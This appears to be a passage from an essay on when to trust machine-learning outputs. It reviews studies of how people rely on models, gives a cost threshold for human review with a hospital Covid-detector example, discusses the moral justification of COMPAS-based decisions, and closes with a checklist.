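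Telling people how uncertain a model is doesn't reliably help them decide when to trust it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults tasks such as comparing the sizes of crowds. Participants trusted wrong recommendations even when they could see that the system wasn't confident. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), people who saw a model's range of possible rents stayed closer to its prediction, whether the range was wide or narrow. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy but didn't necessarily improve how they relied on it.

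*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them. A reviewer who makes the same kind of mistake as the model will then trust it most where both are wrong.

These studies mostly used simple models and volunteers with little at stake. Professionals may do better, and a language model's fluently explained answer may be easier or harder to doubt than a predicted price. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions*, also warn that the design of such an experiment can bias participants and change the measured effect. An organization that relies on human review should therefore measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

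The cost threshold shows why this matters. If a review catches only a share d of false outputs and never rejects a true one, it is worth its cost when

p > c/(dL)

With d at 50% and L at 20c, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. At hospital B, a reviewer like this would still let through about 45 of the 91 false "Covid" results. A second doctor who looks at the same x-ray may confuse Covid with SARS for the same reason the detector does. A laboratory test for the virus would be a better check because it doesn't depend on the x-ray.

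### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but not that it can justify every decision people make with it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend and that courts use in deciding whom to release. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A decision that seriously affects someone is morally justified only if that person can contest it and someone is accountable for it.
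2. Nobody can argue with an opaque model, give it mitigating information or hold it responsible.
3. The reliability of its outputs doesn't change this.

They conclude that such decisions need a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model. They add that a score describes a group. Even if it correctly gives the share of 10,000 similar prisoners who are arrested again, it doesn't explain why this prisoner would be.

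A reliabilist can agree with most of this, because reliabilism is a theory of when beliefs are justified, not of when decisions are fair. They can also say that people can contest a decision without a transparent model. A prisoner can show that the court entered the wrong conviction into the model, or that the score is often wrong for people in their situation. Such evidence bears on the local error rate, so a good appeals procedure should make the court's beliefs more accurate and its decisions fairer.

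But even if a court knew that a prisoner would probably be arrested again, it would still have to decide whether that morally justified keeping them in prison. The experiments on reliance also show that the procedure around the model needs careful design, because a judge who sees the score before forming their own view may not be much of a safeguard.

Setting the threshold is also a moral question, because whoever pays for the check is often not the person harmed by an error. Suppose hospital B counts only a tenth of the harm from a false result because the rest falls on patients. It would then treat L as 2c instead of 20c, set its threshold at 50% and accept all its "Covid" results, almost half of which are false. L should therefore include the harm to everyone affected.

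### A checklist

Someone deciding what to do with an output can work through these steps:

1. Decide what the belief is for. Estimate what a check would cost, what a mistake would cost everyone affected, and what it would cost to go without an answer.
2. Choose the setting and the group of similar cases before looking at the model's errors.
3. Look for reasons to doubt this output, such as an unusual input, a known shortcut or a recent change in the setting.
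4. Estimate the error rate from a random sample of checked cases in that group. Use the upper bound if many decisions depend on it.
5. Accept the output if the rate is below c/L and nothing from step 3 casts doubt on it. Otherwise, check it with a method that doesn't share the model's weakness, or set it aside if a check would cost more than going without.
6. If the decision seriously affects someone, give them a way to contest it and name a person who is responsible.
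7. Repeat the judgment when the model, its settings, the population or the use changes, and whenever an unexpected error turns up. Check a fresh random sample at regular intervals as well, because some changes give no warning.
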